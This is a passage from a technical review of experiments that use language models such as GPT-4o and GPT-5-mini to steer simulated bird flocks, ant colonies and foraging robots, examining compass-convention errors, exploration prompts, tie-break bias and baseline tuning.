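where a positive *d* means a turn to the right and a negative one a turn to the left. For a heading of 10 and a target of 350, this gives 160 − 180 = −20. The program then limits *d* to the maximum turn.

Plain subtraction doesn't fully explain the fault that remained in version 4. Subtraction gives the wrong direction only when the shorter turn passes through north, and it does so for both clockwise and counterclockwise turns. From 350 to 10, for example, it gives 340 degrees left instead of 20 right. The researchers noticed mistakes mainly with counterclockwise turns, which would fit a model that calculates the size of the turn correctly but always adds it to the heading. A bird heading 100 degrees with a target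 of 80 would then go to 105 instead of 95. The instruction to choose the shortest path could correct either mistake, and the paper does not list the faulty headings that would distinguish them.

Averaging headings has the same problem. The plain average of 350 and 10 is 180, due south, although both birds are flying almost due north. The correct average, 0, comes from treating each heading *h* as an arrow of length 1, adding up the arrows' eastward parts (sin *h*) and northward parts (cos *h*), and taking the direction of the total. For 350 and 10, the eastward parts cancel and the northward parts add up, so the total points north. If two neighbours fly in exactly opposite directions, their arrows cancel and there is no average direction, so NetLogo's program keeps the bird's current heading.

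The five prompts never mention any of this. Version 5 tells GPT-4o to take the shortest path "to align with the average heading of neighbors", but it doesn't explain how to average headings, and the shortest-path instruction doesn't cover cohesion. A bird heading 5 degrees, with neighbours at 350 and 10, should turn left towards 0. If the model averages the neighbours' headings to 180, the shortest path is to the right, so the bird turns the wrong way even though it follows the new instruction.

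### A right answer from a wrong calculation

Jimenez-Romero and colleagues printed a sample reply to the final prompt, with a rationale that readers can use to check GPT-4o's working. In this example, the bird is heading 138 degrees, and its one neighbour, at (0.53, −3.69), is heading 248 degrees.

The neighbour is too far away for separation to apply. To align, the bird should turn towards 248 degrees, which is clockwise, so it turns the full 5 degrees to 143 degrees. To cohere, it should turn towards the neighbour's position at 171.8 degrees. This is also clockwise, so it turns another 3 degrees to 146 degrees.

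GPT-4o's answer of 146 is correct, but its working is wrong. For cohesion it again used 248, the direction in which the neighbour is flying, instead of 171.8, the direction from the agent to the neighbour. It still got 146 only because both directions are clockwise from 143 and the cap reduces both turns to 3 degrees. Using the wrong compass convention would also have given the right answer here.

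The mistake becomes visible if the same bird starts at 200 degrees. The bird first aligns to 205. Its neighbour is to the left, so the correct cohesion turn takes it to 202, but mistakenly turning towards 248 takes it to 208.

| Direction used for cohesion | New heading from 138 | New heading from 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 171.8: where the neighbour lies (correct) | 146 | 202 |
| 278.2: same position, mathematical convention | 146 | 208 |
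| 248: where the neighbour is heading | 146 | 208 |

With this neighbour, the confusion would change the turn for about four in ten starting headings. So comparing final headings with those of the rule-based program, as the researchers did for version 2, would miss more than half of these mistakes.

The prompt may have contributed to the confusion because it describes alignment as "average heading of neighbors" and cohesion as "average heading towards flockmates", two phrases that differ mainly in a preposition. Describing cohesion as "the direction from you to your neighbours' average position" might have prevented the confusion, and would have tested the effect of wording while keeping the meaning nearly constant.

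One reply can't show how often GPT-4o made this mistake. If it did so regularly, its birds would have had two alignment rules and no cohesion rule, so they would have matched their neighbours' direction without moving closer to them.

### How individual errors weaken a flock

A common measure of alignment uses the same arrows as the correct average. Add the arrows of all *N* birds and divide the length of the total by *N*:

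$$\varphi = \frac{1}{N}\left|\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\sin h_i,\ \cos h_i)\right|$$

If all birds fly the same way, φ is 1. For a large flock with random headings, it is close to 0. Two birds heading 350° and 10° score 0.98, two at right angles score 0.71, and two flying in opposite directions score 0. φ describes the whole population, so two tight flocks of equal size flying in opposite directions also score 0.

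In 1995, Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel type of phase transition in a system of self-driven particles*, used this measure to study what errors do to a group. Their particles move at constant speed and have only one rule. At each step, a particle takes the average direction of all particles within a fixed radius, including itself, plus a random error:

$$\theta(t+1) = \langle\theta(t)\rangle_r + \Delta\theta$$

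The error Δθ is equally likely to be anywhere between −η/2 and η/2. With little noise and enough particles, the particles all end up moving in the same direction, which isn't set in advance. As η rises, alignment weakens, and beyond a critical value it disappears. Vicsek and colleagues estimated this value at about 2.9 radians for a very large group at the density they studied most closely, which allows errors of up to 83 degrees to either side.

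That is a generous tolerance, but the way order disappears is instructive. Suppose the birds all know the correct direction and miss it independently by up to 83 degrees. Their alignment would then be

$$\frac{\sin(1.45)}{1.45} \approx 0.68$$

where 1.45 is 83 degrees in radians. In Vicsek's model the same errors reduce alignment to nothing, because the particles have no correct direction to return to. Each takes its direction from neighbours that have just made errors of their own. More neighbours make the average more reliable, and Vicsek and colleagues found that at constant noise, alignment rose with density.

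The figure of 83 degrees doesn't carry over to GPT-4o's birds, because their errors are neither evenly spread nor independent. *Phase transitions in systems of self-propelled agents and related network models*, a later paper on related models, found that even the kind of transition depends on how the noise enters. Birds that share a prompt are likely to share mistakes. If every bird turned 2 degrees too far to the right at every step, the flock would fly in a circle with φ still at 1. The convention error is more damaging because it depends on where the neighbours are. Two birds side by side can have neighbours in different directions, so the same mistake can send them different ways.

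### Five birds in a flock of thirty

The published test used 30 birds and ran for 800 steps, with five seeds. GPT-4o steered only five of the birds, and NetLogo's rules steered the other 25. For comparison, the researchers ran a flock of 30 rule-based birds. (The program on Modeling Commons creates 50 birds, so it isn't set up exactly as in the paper.)

The researchers counted a bird's aligned neighbours, which were birds more than 1 and at most 5 units away with headings within 15 degrees of its own.

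| Birds | Average number of aligned neighbours |
|---|---|
| 5 model-driven birds in the mixed flock | 6.27 |
| 25 rule-based birds in the mixed flock | 9.23 |
| 30 rule-based birds on their own | 11.42 |

The model-driven birds had about a third fewer aligned neighbours than the rule-based birds around them. They tended to stay at the edge of the flock and collided much less often (a collision was any approach to within 1 unit). Headings differed slightly more in the mixed flock than in the rule-based one (Cohen's *d* of 0.16).

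The rule-based birds also did worse in the mixed flock, and Jimenez-Romero and colleagues suggest that the model-driven birds disturbed them slightly. The figures give this some support. A bird with 24 rule-based companions instead of 29 would be expected to have about 9.5 aligned neighbours among them, even if the five model-driven birds never counted as aligned. The observed average was 9.23, including any model-driven birds that did count. However, there were only five runs, with no published figures for the variation between them, so the gap could also be chance.

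The model-driven birds kept to the edge. The researchers describe this behaviour as conservative and suggest that GPT-4o may represent distance differently from the simulation. Judging by the sample reply, another possible reason is that a bird that confuses the two kinds of heading doesn't follow the cohesion rule, which pulls edge birds inwards.

A third explanation lies in the program's code. NetLogo worlds wrap round by default, so a bird leaving on the right reappears on the left. The rule-based birds take this into account, but the code that writes the prompts only subtracts one bird's coordinates from the other's. If the flock's world wraps, the prompt places a neighbour just across the right-hand edge far away to the left, and even a flawless calculation would send the bird the wrong way.

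The lower number of collisions may likewise be due more to NetLogo's rule than to GPT-4o's caution. A rule-based bird that gets too close to another turns away from the other bird's heading, not from its position, so if both have the same heading, it does not turn. Alignment and cohesion are switched off at such short range, so the two fly on side by side and count as colliding at every step. GPT-4o received only the words "separation turn". If it interpreted them as moving away from the other bird, as most readers would, it followed a better rule for avoiding collisions than NetLogo's.

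This test can't show whether the prompt produces a flock, because most of the birds didn't depend on it. If the 25 rule-based birds flew in perfect alignment and the other five in random directions, φ would still be about 0.84. A useful control would have replaced those five with birds that ignore their neighbours and fly straight ahead, to show how many aligned neighbours a bird has by chance.

The researchers did not measure a flock in which GPT-4o steered every bird, possibly because each request took on the order of seconds. A run with 30 model-driven birds needs 24,000 requests, which would take more than 13 hours if they were sent one at a time and took two seconds each. Yet such a flock is where Vicsek's feedback would matter, because each bird would take its direction from neighbours prone to the same mistakes. The researchers also report no scores for versions 1 to 4, so their description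 is the only evidence of how the compass convention affected the flock.

### Older and newer models

GPT-4o's birds were already an improvement on earlier attempts. In *Challenges Faced by Large Language Models in Solving Multi-Agent Flocking*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo a harder task, in which several agents had to form a circle, a lattice or a V while keeping a set distance. The prompt told the agents to keep Reynolds's rules in mind. In nearly 60% of the circle tests, the five agents gathered at one point instead. Pairs told to stay 10 units apart sometimes met and sometimes drifted away from each other.

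In one test the researchers held one agent still at x = 17.04 while the other, at x = −16.96, decided where to go. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrongly placed the stationary agent on its left instead of its right. Li and colleagues suspect that the model overlooked the minus sign. These agents had to write their reasoning before their answer, as in version 4 of the bird prompt, but that isn't enough if the reasoning is poor. About 80% of the tests with the newer GPT-4-Turbo failed because its answers didn't follow the required format.

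Models improved, but researchers still added code to support them. *LLM-Flock* (Li and Zhou, 2025), whose tests included GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, added a programmed collision check. *Benchmarking LLMs' Swarm intelligence* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2025) simplified the geometry instead. It tested 13 models, including o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, on a grid where agents move from square to square and see only a 5 × 5 area. Flocking generally got the highest scores of the five tasks. It isn't clear how much the absence of angles contributed, because each task had its own scoring.

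*Collective order from language models without communication, memory or shared context* (Wang, November 2026) is the closest test with current models. In it, either GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 steers all 12 birds. Six birds fly in each direction round a three-lane track. Each bird sees two squares ahead and behind, and can move ahead, move ahead into a neighbouring lane, or stay put. A move that would cause a collision doesn't happen. Order means that every lane carries traffic in one direction only, and no prompt includes an instruction to do this.

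Wang compared two prompts that were identical except that one included a sentence offering a tool for random choice. With the tool, the model could set the odds for each move and have the program draw one. Wang ran each combination of model, prompt and starting position once, for 100 rounds.

| Model and starting positions | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, evenly spaced | Lanes never sorted | Lanes sorted |
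| GPT-6.2 Astra, random | Lanes never sorted | Not sorted at the end |
| Claude Opus 5.5, evenly spaced | Sorted for good from round 49 | Sorted for good from round 72 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, random | Sorted for good from round 62 | Sorted for good from round 76 |

Adding randomness helped GPT-6.2 Astra's traffic and slowed Claude Opus 5.5's. Wang attributes this to how much each model's answers vary. When a blocked bird faced the same situation again, Claude Opus 5.5 changed its answer about half the time and GPT-6.2 Astra about one time in twenty. Two birds that meet head-on stay stuck if they keep repeating the same move, so GPT-6.2 Astra's birds needed the added randomness. Claude Opus 5.5's birds already varied enough, and more randomness disturbed lanes that were beginning to settle. Each combination was run only once, so the differences in timing could be due to chance, but the difference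 in how often the models changed their answers is based on many more decisions.

Wang's birds can't turn round, so their headings never have to converge, and the experiment doesn't test alignment in the sense of Reynolds or Vicsek. It also avoids the compass problem, because the prompt identifies each square by its distance ahead of or behind the bird. The ants got relative directions in version 5 of their prompt, but GPT-4o's birds never did. The code could have told GPT-4o that a neighbour was 33 degrees to the left, which would have made a compass convention unnecessary.

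## Two paths to food: telling ants when to explore

The GPT-4o ants stayed near their nest until version 8 of the prompt told them to search. *LLM-Powered Swarms* (Rahman, Schranz and Hayat, June 2025, revised 2026) reports a similar problem in a much simpler simulation, where each ant could only choose between a short and a long path to food. With the first prompt, the ants never explored. The final prompt told them when to explore, and their choices then improved much faster than those of a rule-based version, though the prompt itself prescribed most of that improvement.

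### Ant colony optimization

The simulation's rules come from ant colony optimization, a method from the early 1990s that uses simulated ants to find short routes through a network. Dorigo, Birattari and Stützle (2006), in *Ant Colony Optimization*, explain it with the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour that visits every city once. Each ant builds a tour one city at a time. From city *i*, it goes to city *j* with probability

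$$p_{ij} = \frac{\tau_{ij}^{\alpha}\,(1/d_{ij})^{\beta}}{\sum_{l}\tau_{il}^{\alpha}\,(1/d_{il})^{\beta}}$$

Here τ is the pheromone on the link between two cities, *d* is the distance, and the sum covers the cities the ant has yet to visit. α and β set how much weight pheromone and distance get. If α and β are both 1 and two paths have equal pheromone but one is twice as long, an ant takes the shorter path two times out of three.

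When the ants have finished their tours, the program updates the pheromone:

$$\tau_{ij} \leftarrow (1-\rho)\,\tau_{ij} + \sum_k \frac{Q}{L_k}$$

A fraction ρ of the pheromone on each link evaporates, and every ant *k* that used the link adds a constant *Q* divided by the length *L* of its tour. Shorter tours therefore leave more pheromone on each link, and evaporation gradually removes the traces of bad tours.

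These ants explore because the program draws each choice at random from the probabilities, so some ants still take the less attractive option. Some later versions control exploration more directly. In Ant Colony System, an ant takes the best-looking link with a fixed probability and otherwise chooses at random using the formula's probabilities. The MAX–MIN Ant System keeps the pheromone on every link above a minimum, so every link keeps some chance of being chosen. Programmers also have to decide how much their ants should explore, but they can set the amount with a number.

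### Ants that never tried the other path

Rahman and colleagues gave a language model a separate prompt for each of the three operations: choosing a path, adding pheromone and evaporating it. In the June 2025 version, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, they asked for a path choice "that balances the pheromone level and the distance". After 50 steps, the short path had 44.2 units of pheromone and the long one 0.19, compared with 37.6 and 1.7 in the rule-based version. The rule-based version needed 179 steps to reach a similar ratio. The researchers took this as a sign that a language model's reasoning can sometimes outperform strictly following an algorithm.

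However, ants that never try the long path would also produce a very lopsided trail. The pheromone figures are also hard to interpret because the second prompt told the model to update the levels "to reflect the quality of the chosen path" but gave no formula. The 44.2 units therefore depend both on how often the ants took the short path and on how much the model added each time. Language models can also get arithmetic wrong. When one small model run on the researchers' own computer added 20 to each of 12,454 and 213,332, it returned 12,674 and 13,332.

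The 2026 revision looked at exploration directly. Its first prompt gave the ant the path lengths and pheromone levels, and produced 0% exploration. This is unsurprising, because the short path is better on length from the start and also on pheromone once an ant has used it. A rule-based ant would still take the long path occasionally, because the program draws its choice at random, but a language model asked for a good choice can give the same answer every time.

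An earlier test is consistent with this. To measure response times, the researchers had written versions of the path-choice prompt with about 75, 330 and 582 tokens, and all three produced the same answer. This consistency would be useful in a benchmark, but the simulated ants needed some variation in their choices.

### Exploring on schedule

The final prompt included the current phase of the run and instructed the ant to explore early and exploit (settle on the better path) late. Rahman and colleagues ran 30 trials of 18 iterations with this prompt and with the rule-based version. The table shows the share of choices for the short path.

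| Phase | Model-driven ants | Rule-based ants |
|---|---|---|
| First | 52.2% | 61.1% |
| Middle | 86.7% | 71.7% |
| Last | 100% | 72.8% |

These percentages fit phases of six iterations each, or 180 choices per phase over the 30 trials (52.2%, for example, is 94 out of 180). The model-driven trials took 1,620 prompts, which is three per iteration, so only one ant chose a path in each iteration. The "colony" in each trial is therefore 18 ants choosing one after another, and each can respond to the pheromone remaining after the earlier ants' choices.

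The gap in the last phase is far too large to be chance. Chance might explain the gap in the first phase, since the margin of error on the difference is about 10 points even if every choice is treated as independent.

Language models are bad at choosing at random, but the ants could have split almost evenly in the first phase without doing so. If each ant told to explore picked the path with less pheromone, successive ants would alternate between the two. The order of the choices within each trial would show whether this happened.

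### Was there anything to learn?

The researchers also scored the ants on "learning efficiency", which depends on their moving from exploring early in the run to taking the short path late in it. The final prompt tells the ants to follow the same schedule, so an ant that obeys it will score well whether or not it has learned anything from the trail. A program that ignored pheromone would also score well if it tossed a coin for six iterations, took the short path 87% of the time for the next six, and always took it after that.

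It also isn't clear what the ants could have learned. In the travelling salesman problem, an ant knows the distance to the next city but not which complete tour is shortest, and it can learn that from the trail. With only two paths, an ant needs only their lengths to choose the shorter one, and the first prompt already included them.

If the aim is to take the short path as often as possible, exploring lowers the score. Over all 18 iterations, the model-driven ants took the short path 80% of the time and the rule-based ants 69%, while the ants with the first prompt seem to have taken it every time. Exploring would be worthwhile if the prompt didn't include the path lengths, or if the short path closed halfway through the run and the ants had to notice.

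The rule-based ants also look worse than they are because the comparison stops at 18 iterations. By 200 iterations, they took the short path about 98% of the time. They are slow, but their speed depends on the settings. When one path is twice as long as the other and the pheromone is equal, raising β from 1 to 3 raises the probability of taking the short path from 67% to 89%, and a β of 5 raises it to 97%. A programmer could also write the equivalent of the final prompt in code by setting β to 0 in the first phase, which makes the choice even as long as the pheromone is equal, and increasing it later. Comparing the model with ants on this schedule would show whether the model contributes anything beyond following the schedule.

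Two small changes to the prompt would test the same thing more easily: telling an ant in the first iteration that the run is in its last phase, and swapping the two pheromone levels in the last phase. If the ants still took the short path every time, their choices would not depend on the trail, and the simulation would lack the mechanism that makes ant colony optimization a collective method.

The edit raised exploration in the first phase from zero to almost half of all choices. But it changed the content of the instructions, adding both a fact (the phase) and a rule for using it. The result shows that the model could follow a schedule, but not that it could work out when exploring was worthwhile.

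### Birds told to move "slightly"

The same study also simulated a flock of birds, using much less specific prompts. Each bird received a separate prompt for each of Reynolds's three rules, and a program combined the three answers into a new velocity. The separation prompt told the bird to avoid getting "too close" to others, and the cohesion prompt told it to move "slightly" towards the average position of its neighbours. In 30 trials with three birds and five steps, the model-driven birds did worse than the rule-based ones, and their results varied more.

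In the June 2025 prompts, separation and cohesion both apply to birds within a radius *R*. If *R* is the same for both, a bird must avoid and approach the same neighbour. In a coded flock, the programmer settles such conflicts, but here the balance depends on how the model interprets "too close" in one request and "slightly" in another, and neither request includes the model's answer to the other.

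The alignment prompt has a different ambiguity. It tells the bird to align its velocity with the average of its neighbours and to return a vector to apply to its own velocity. Suppose a bird is flying east at (1, 0) and its neighbours are flying north at (0, 1). To match them, it must add (−1, 1) to its velocity. If the model instead returns the neighbours' velocity and the program adds that, the bird's velocity becomes (1, 1), so it flies northeast and 41% faster. Rahman and colleagues mention that the model sometimes misapplied one of the three rules, but they don't trace this to any particular phrase.

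The revised study also gives each flock an overall fitness score, described as the average of three metrics, but the printed formula divides their sum by 2 instead of 3. If the researchers used this formula, every score is 1.5 times the true average, so three metrics of 0.6 would give a fitness of 0.9. The two flocks would still rank in the same order, but their scores would not be comparable with averages from other studies. If the 2 is only a misprint, the scores are unaffected.

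The ant and bird tasks differ in too many ways to attribute the ants' success to precise instructions and the birds' failure to vague ones. An ant answers with one of two words, while a bird has to calculate two numbers three times per step. Five steps is also very little time for a flock to form. Speed was a practical limit, since four birds in the 2025 version took 69 seconds to complete ten steps, compared with 0.0019 seconds for the rule-based program. A direct test of precise wording would keep the birds and replace "slightly" with a fixed fraction of the distance.

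### When a tie decides which trail wins

When two paths are equally good, an ant has no difference in length to guide its choice, and the language model may choose by habit, such as by naming the first option on the list. Such a habit matters more for ants than for an agent working alone, because every choice changes the trail that later ants follow.

Jean-Louis Deneubourg and colleagues studied such ties with real Argentine ants, in an experiment that inspired ant colony optimization. They connected a nest to food with two bridges of equal length. As Dorigo and colleagues describe it, the ants first chose at random, until by chance one bridge had slightly more pheromone. That bridge attracted more ants, which added more pheromone, until the whole colony used it. Over many repetitions, the colony settled on each bridge about half the time.

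A simple rule reproduces this behaviour. If *A* ants have used the left bridge and *B* the right one, the next ant goes left with probability

$$P = \frac{(k+A)^n}{(k+A)^n+(k+B)^n}$$

The number *k* sets how much traffic it takes before the trail has much influence, and *n* sets how strongly ants favour the busier bridge. Values of about 20 for *k* and 2 for *n* fit the experiments well.

With these values, the colony explores early and exploits late without any instruction about phases. After one ant has gone left, the next has only a 52% chance of going left, because *k* is much larger than the one-ant difference between the bridges. With 100 ants on the left and 50 on the right, the chance is 75%. The trail reflects how far the run has progressed, so the ants don't need to know this themselves.

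The same rule shows what a biased tie-break could do. The following is an illustration, not a result from the two-path study. Suppose a language model steers the first ten ants and has a habit of answering "left" when it sees no clear difference, so all ten go left. The next ant follows the rule and goes left with probability

$$\frac{30^2}{30^2+20^2} \approx 0.69$$

If the first 20 ants all go left, this rises to 0.80. Ants that followed the rule from the start would produce ten lefts in a row in only about one colony in 190.

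How much the habit matters depends on *k* and *n*. In *The Trail Less Traveled* (2012), Lanan, Dornhaus and colleagues give values from earlier experiments for Argentine ants and for *Lasius niger*, the black garden ant. The table compares them with a hypothetical ant that responds proportionally (*n* = 1).

| Ant | *k* | *n* | Next ant goes left after 10 lefts | After 20 lefts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
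| Proportional (hypothetical) | 20 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Argentine ant | 20 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Black garden ant | 6 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

When *n* is 1, the early lead persists but doesn't grow on average. After ten lefts, the expected probability of going left stays at 0.60 however many ants follow. When *n* is 2, the lead tends to grow. An instruction such as "follow the strongest pheromone" corresponds to a very large *n*. A single ant's lead is then enough to send every later ant the same way, so whatever decides the first ant's choice can decide the whole run.

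The illustration leaves out evaporation, which would gradually weaken the influence of the first ants, and it counts each ant as one unit of pheromone. The choice of unit matters because the effect of *k* depends on how it compares with the amount of pheromone on the trail. Lanan and colleagues simulated colonies with four identical food sources, in which each returning ant added 0.02 units and a tenth of the pheromone evaporated at every step. They scored how unevenly the ants used the sources, from 0 (all four equally) to 1 (only one source). With *n* at 2, the median score was 0.60 when *k* was 0 but only 0.03 when *k* was 20, because 20 was so large compared with the amount of pheromone that the ants hardly responded to the trails. In a simulation with other units, ants with *k* = 20 may behave quite differently.

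Nor does the formula necessarily describe what a single ant does. Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012), in *Individual rules for trail pattern formation in Argentine ants (Linepithema humile)*, point out that earlier researchers fitted it to the outcome for the whole colony. They tracked individual ants in an open arena and found that an ant's average turn was proportional to

$$\frac{L-R}{L+R}$$

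where *L* and *R* are the pheromone levels to its left and right. This response is proportional, like the hypothetical ant in the table, yet in simulations with two bridges about 70% of the ants ended up on the same one. Perna and colleagues explain the difference by the randomness of the ants' movement. An ant that aims slightly to one side, and wanders as it walks, reaches the fork on that side disproportionately often. A prompt that told each ant to favour the stronger trail disproportionately would therefore put into the individual's instruction something that, in these ants, results from a milder preference combined with noise. A model that always gives the same answer supplies no noise of its own.

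A biased tie-break is hard to spot in a single run because real colonies also settle on one of two equal bridges. The bias shows only over many runs. According to *Key Factors for the Emergence of Collective Decision in Invertebrates*, animal groups offered two identical options choose one at random, so over repeated trials the share using a given option clusters near 0% and near 100%. If the model had a strong habit of answering "left", nearly all the runs would cluster at the same end.

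Swapping the labels would also have been a simple, useful check in the two-path test. The June 2025 prompt ended with a request for the name of the chosen path, "short or long", always in that order. A preference for the first option, or for the word "short", would have looked exactly like a preference for the shorter path. Calling the paths A and B, and switching which one was shorter from trial to trial, would have distinguished a preference for the shorter path from the other two.

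## Foraging robots that consult the model at three points

GPT-4o decided every step of every ant, so any gap in the prompt could affect the whole search. In *LLM-Foraging* (Li, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2026), ordinary program code moves the simulated robots, and each robot consults a language model at only three points, where the model picks from a short list of actions. These robots collected more than conventionally tuned ones in 33 of 36 test configurations. The researchers did not try other wordings, so it is still unknown whether the design makes a swarm less sensitive to its prompt.

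### The controller underneath

The program code follows a controller that Hecker and Moses (2015), in *Beyond pheromones*, modelled on desert seed-harvester ants. A robot leaves the nest in a random direction, travels for a while and then searches by a random walk. When it finds a resource, it counts the others nearby (*c*) and carries one home. It then returns to the place of its last find, a habit that biologists call site fidelity, with probability

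$$P = e^{-\lambda}\sum_{i=0}^{c}\frac{\lambda^i}{i!}$$

λ sets how many other resources a robot must have counted before it is likely to go back. If λ is 2, a robot goes back 14% of the time after counting no other resources, 68% after counting two, and 95% after counting four. A robot that doesn't go back heads for a location from a shared list, which serves as the swarm's pheromone because entries fade with time. If the list is empty, it picks a new place at random. The same formula, with a different λ, determines whether a robot adds its own find to the list.

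Seven numbers control all this, including the two λs and the probability of giving up a search. A genetic algorithm tunes them by simulating many candidate sets, then combining and slightly altering the best ones.

### Three questions and a short list

Li and colleagues replaced three of the controller's decisions with requests to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini.

| When the robot asks | Allowed answers | What the original controller does |
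|---|---|---|
| After delivering a resource | Last find, shared location or new search | Applies the formula, then tries the shared list |
| On returning empty-handed | The same three | Uses a shared location if there is one, otherwise a new one |
| After 60 seconds of failed search, then every 30 seconds | Keep searching or return to the nest | Gives up with a fixed probability at each point on its route |

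The prompt gives the robot's information, such as how many resources it counted and how many shared locations are active, and lists the allowed answers. GPT-5-mini returns one of them with a short rationale, which the program saves but doesn't use. If the answer is late, unreadable or not on the list, the original controller decides.

The robots fell back on the code only three times in 53,189 requests. In the first version of the bird simulation, by contrast, most answers were unreadable. The newer model may explain part of the difference, since Li and colleagues did not test an older one with the same list.

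*CommandSwarm* (2026) applies a similar safeguard to whole plans. A model turns a spoken or typed command into a behaviour tree, a structured plan of robot actions. The program runs the tree only if a parser can read it and every action in it is on a list of permitted actions.

These checks catch invalid answers but not bad ones. In the sample prompt that Li and colleagues printed, there are no shared locations, but following one is still an allowed answer. GPT-5-mini sensibly sent the robot back to its last find, where the robot had counted two other resources. But the model's rationale also includes the phrase "robot is set to use site fidelity", and the printed prompt contains no such setting. The controller does have a flag that turns on whenever a robot picks something up. If the full prompt includes this flag under a name like "use site fidelity", the model may have interpreted a record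 of the last pickup as an instruction. The robot would then return to its last find after every delivery, however many other resources it had counted there.

### Thirty-three wins out of thirty-six

The tests used teams of 4, 6, 8 or 10 simulated TurtleBot3s, which are small wheeled robots. The square arenas were 6, 8 or 10 metres wide and held 64, 128 or 256 resources. The resources lay in four equal clusters, in a mix of large and small clusters (the "power law" layout), or at random. Li and colleagues ran each of the 36 combinations ten times with each controller, and each run lasted 20 simulated minutes.

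The model-driven robots delivered 22.9 more resources per trial on average. Their lead averaged 70% across the combinations, with 142% for clustered resources, 49% for power-law placement and 19% for random placement. The tuned controller did better in three combinations, all with random placement in the largest arena, and by at most 7%.

This pattern makes sense because all three questions concern whether and how to use information about earlier finds. When resources lie at random, one find doesn't help predict where the next will be. Consistent with this, the robots that Hecker and Moses tuned for random layouts with a genetic algorithm almost never returned to a site or shared one.

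### A baseline tuned for one configuration

Li and colleagues tuned the original controller for only one of the 36 configurations in which they tested it, with six robots in the 8-metre arena and the power law layout. Tuning took 600 hours of simulated time, and repeating it for all 36 would have taken about 21,600. The comparison therefore favours a method that needs no tuning for each configuration. Avoiding that tuning is an advantage for someone who doesn't know where the robots will work, but the comparison doesn't show that the model makes better decisions than a well-tuned program.

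Hecker and Moses's results give a rough idea of how much the mismatch matters. In their simulations, robots tuned for a power law layout collected 82% as much on clustered layouts as robots tuned for clusters, and 86% as much on random layouts as robots tuned for those. Multiplying the model-driven robots' relative yield by these percentages estimates their yield relative to a baseline tuned for each layout. For clusters, 2.42 × 0.82 is about 1.98, a lead of 98%.

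| Layout | Reported lead | Estimated lead over a baseline tuned for the layout |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered | 142% | about 98% |
| Power law | 49% | 49% (already tuned for it) |
| Random | 19% | about 2% |

The estimates are crude because the percentages come from another simulator with six robots. By these estimates, the lead on random layouts may be mostly due to the mismatch, but the lead on clustered layouts is too large for the mismatch to explain. The model-driven robots also beat the baseline in the one configuration for which Li and colleagues had tuned it, where the layout, team and arena all matched.

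Weak tuning might account for some of the rest. Li and colleagues' genetic algorithm worked with 10 candidates over 30 generations, and Hecker and Moses's with 100 candidates over 100 generations. Hecker and Moses also repeated the whole process ten times and kept the best result, because a single run can get stuck. One of their runs ended with a strategy only 37% as efficient as the best. (Their simulator was much simpler, which made all this affordable.)

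Unlike the others, the model-driven robots could also go back to the place of their last find after an unsuccessful search. The original controller discards that location when a robot gives up. Each cluster has 16 to 64 resources, so going back is often a good idea.

Replacing the language model with a fixed rule at the same three points would separate these explanations. The rule might send a robot back to its last find if it had counted another resource there, otherwise to a shared location if it had one, and otherwise somewhere new. It might also end each search after a fixed time. If robots with this rule collected as much as those that consulted the model, the gain would come from the extra option and the timing of the decisions, and the model would be unnecessary. Li and colleagues did not run this test.

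### Different arenas, same wording

Across the 36 configurations, the numbers in the prompt changed but the instructions did not. The results show that one prompt worked in many environments, but not that other prompts with the same meaning would have worked as well.

When the model chooses from a short list of actions, many rewordings should not change its choice. But each choice matters more than an ant's single step, because one different answer can send a robot across the arena. The robots made about 148 requests per trial, roughly one per robot per minute.

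At least one phrase in the prompt looks important. According to Zhourobotics' *LLM Foraging Workspace (ROS 2 + Gazebo Classic)*, the documentation for the published code, the prompt includes an instruction to treat returning to the nest as a last resort. The paper doesn't discuss this phrase, which serves the same purpose as the original controller's probability of giving up. Hecker and Moses found that the best value of that probability falls as the swarm grows. A programmer can adjust the probability by a few per cent, but nobody knows how many extra minutes of searching "last resort" adds, or whether "only if necessary" would add the same.

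The order of the list may also influence the model's choice, and in the printed example GPT-5-mini chose the first option. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) found that a model playing a card game strongly favoured certain decks in the first round, before it had any results to learn from. Shuffling the decks reduced the effect of their order but didn't remove it. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), the preference for early positions grows with the number of options, so a list of two or three may be safer than a long one.

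Even a weak preference could grow if robots follow one another's shared locations. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), model-driven agents recommended songs one after another and could see earlier recommendations. For 12 of 13 models, the group's choices moved further from those of independent agents when the list was sorted by popularity than when it was shuffled. The prompt also mentioned the sorting, so a song's position in the list may not be the only cause.

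As with the ants, researchers could test a reworded instruction or a shuffled list on the model alone, because the published program can save the full requests. They would then need to run new simulations only for the wordings that changed many choices.

### Correcting plans after the model has made them

*LLM-Flock*, from two of the same researchers, gives the model more freedom and uses code to correct the results. Its robots must form a shape, such as a triangle or circle, around a given centre.

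The 2024 flocking tests by Li and colleagues show why correction seemed necessary. The GPT-3.5-Turbo agents gathered at one point instead of forming a circle. One agent's written reasoning showed that it had misread "form a circle" as an instruction to move to a place equally far from all the others, which is the centre.

In LLM-Flock, each robot's model therefore starts by writing out positions for the whole team. These plans can all be correct and still conflict. For example, the prompt gives a triangle's centre and the distance between robots, 10 units, but not which way the triangle points. If two robots plan triangles that differ by a 60-degree turn, and each goes to a corner of its own triangle, they can end up 5.8 units apart instead of 10. Li and Zhou found that without a way to agree on a plan, even robots using GPT-5 ended up in collapsed or disorganised formations.

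The robots use code to settle the disagreement. Each robot counts its neighbours within communication range. If its best-connected neighbour has more connections than it does, the robot adopts that neighbour's plan. Each robot then takes the nearest free position in its plan. With this procedure, GPT-5's robots consistently formed the required shape. Specifying the triangle's direction in the prompt might also have reduced the conflict, as naming the compass convention did for the birds, but Li and Zhou did not test that.

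The procedure selects a plan by its author's connections, regardless of its quality. In one failed run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet drew a distorted circle for ten robots, and the code organised the whole team around it. Individual mistakes would have left the robots disorganised.

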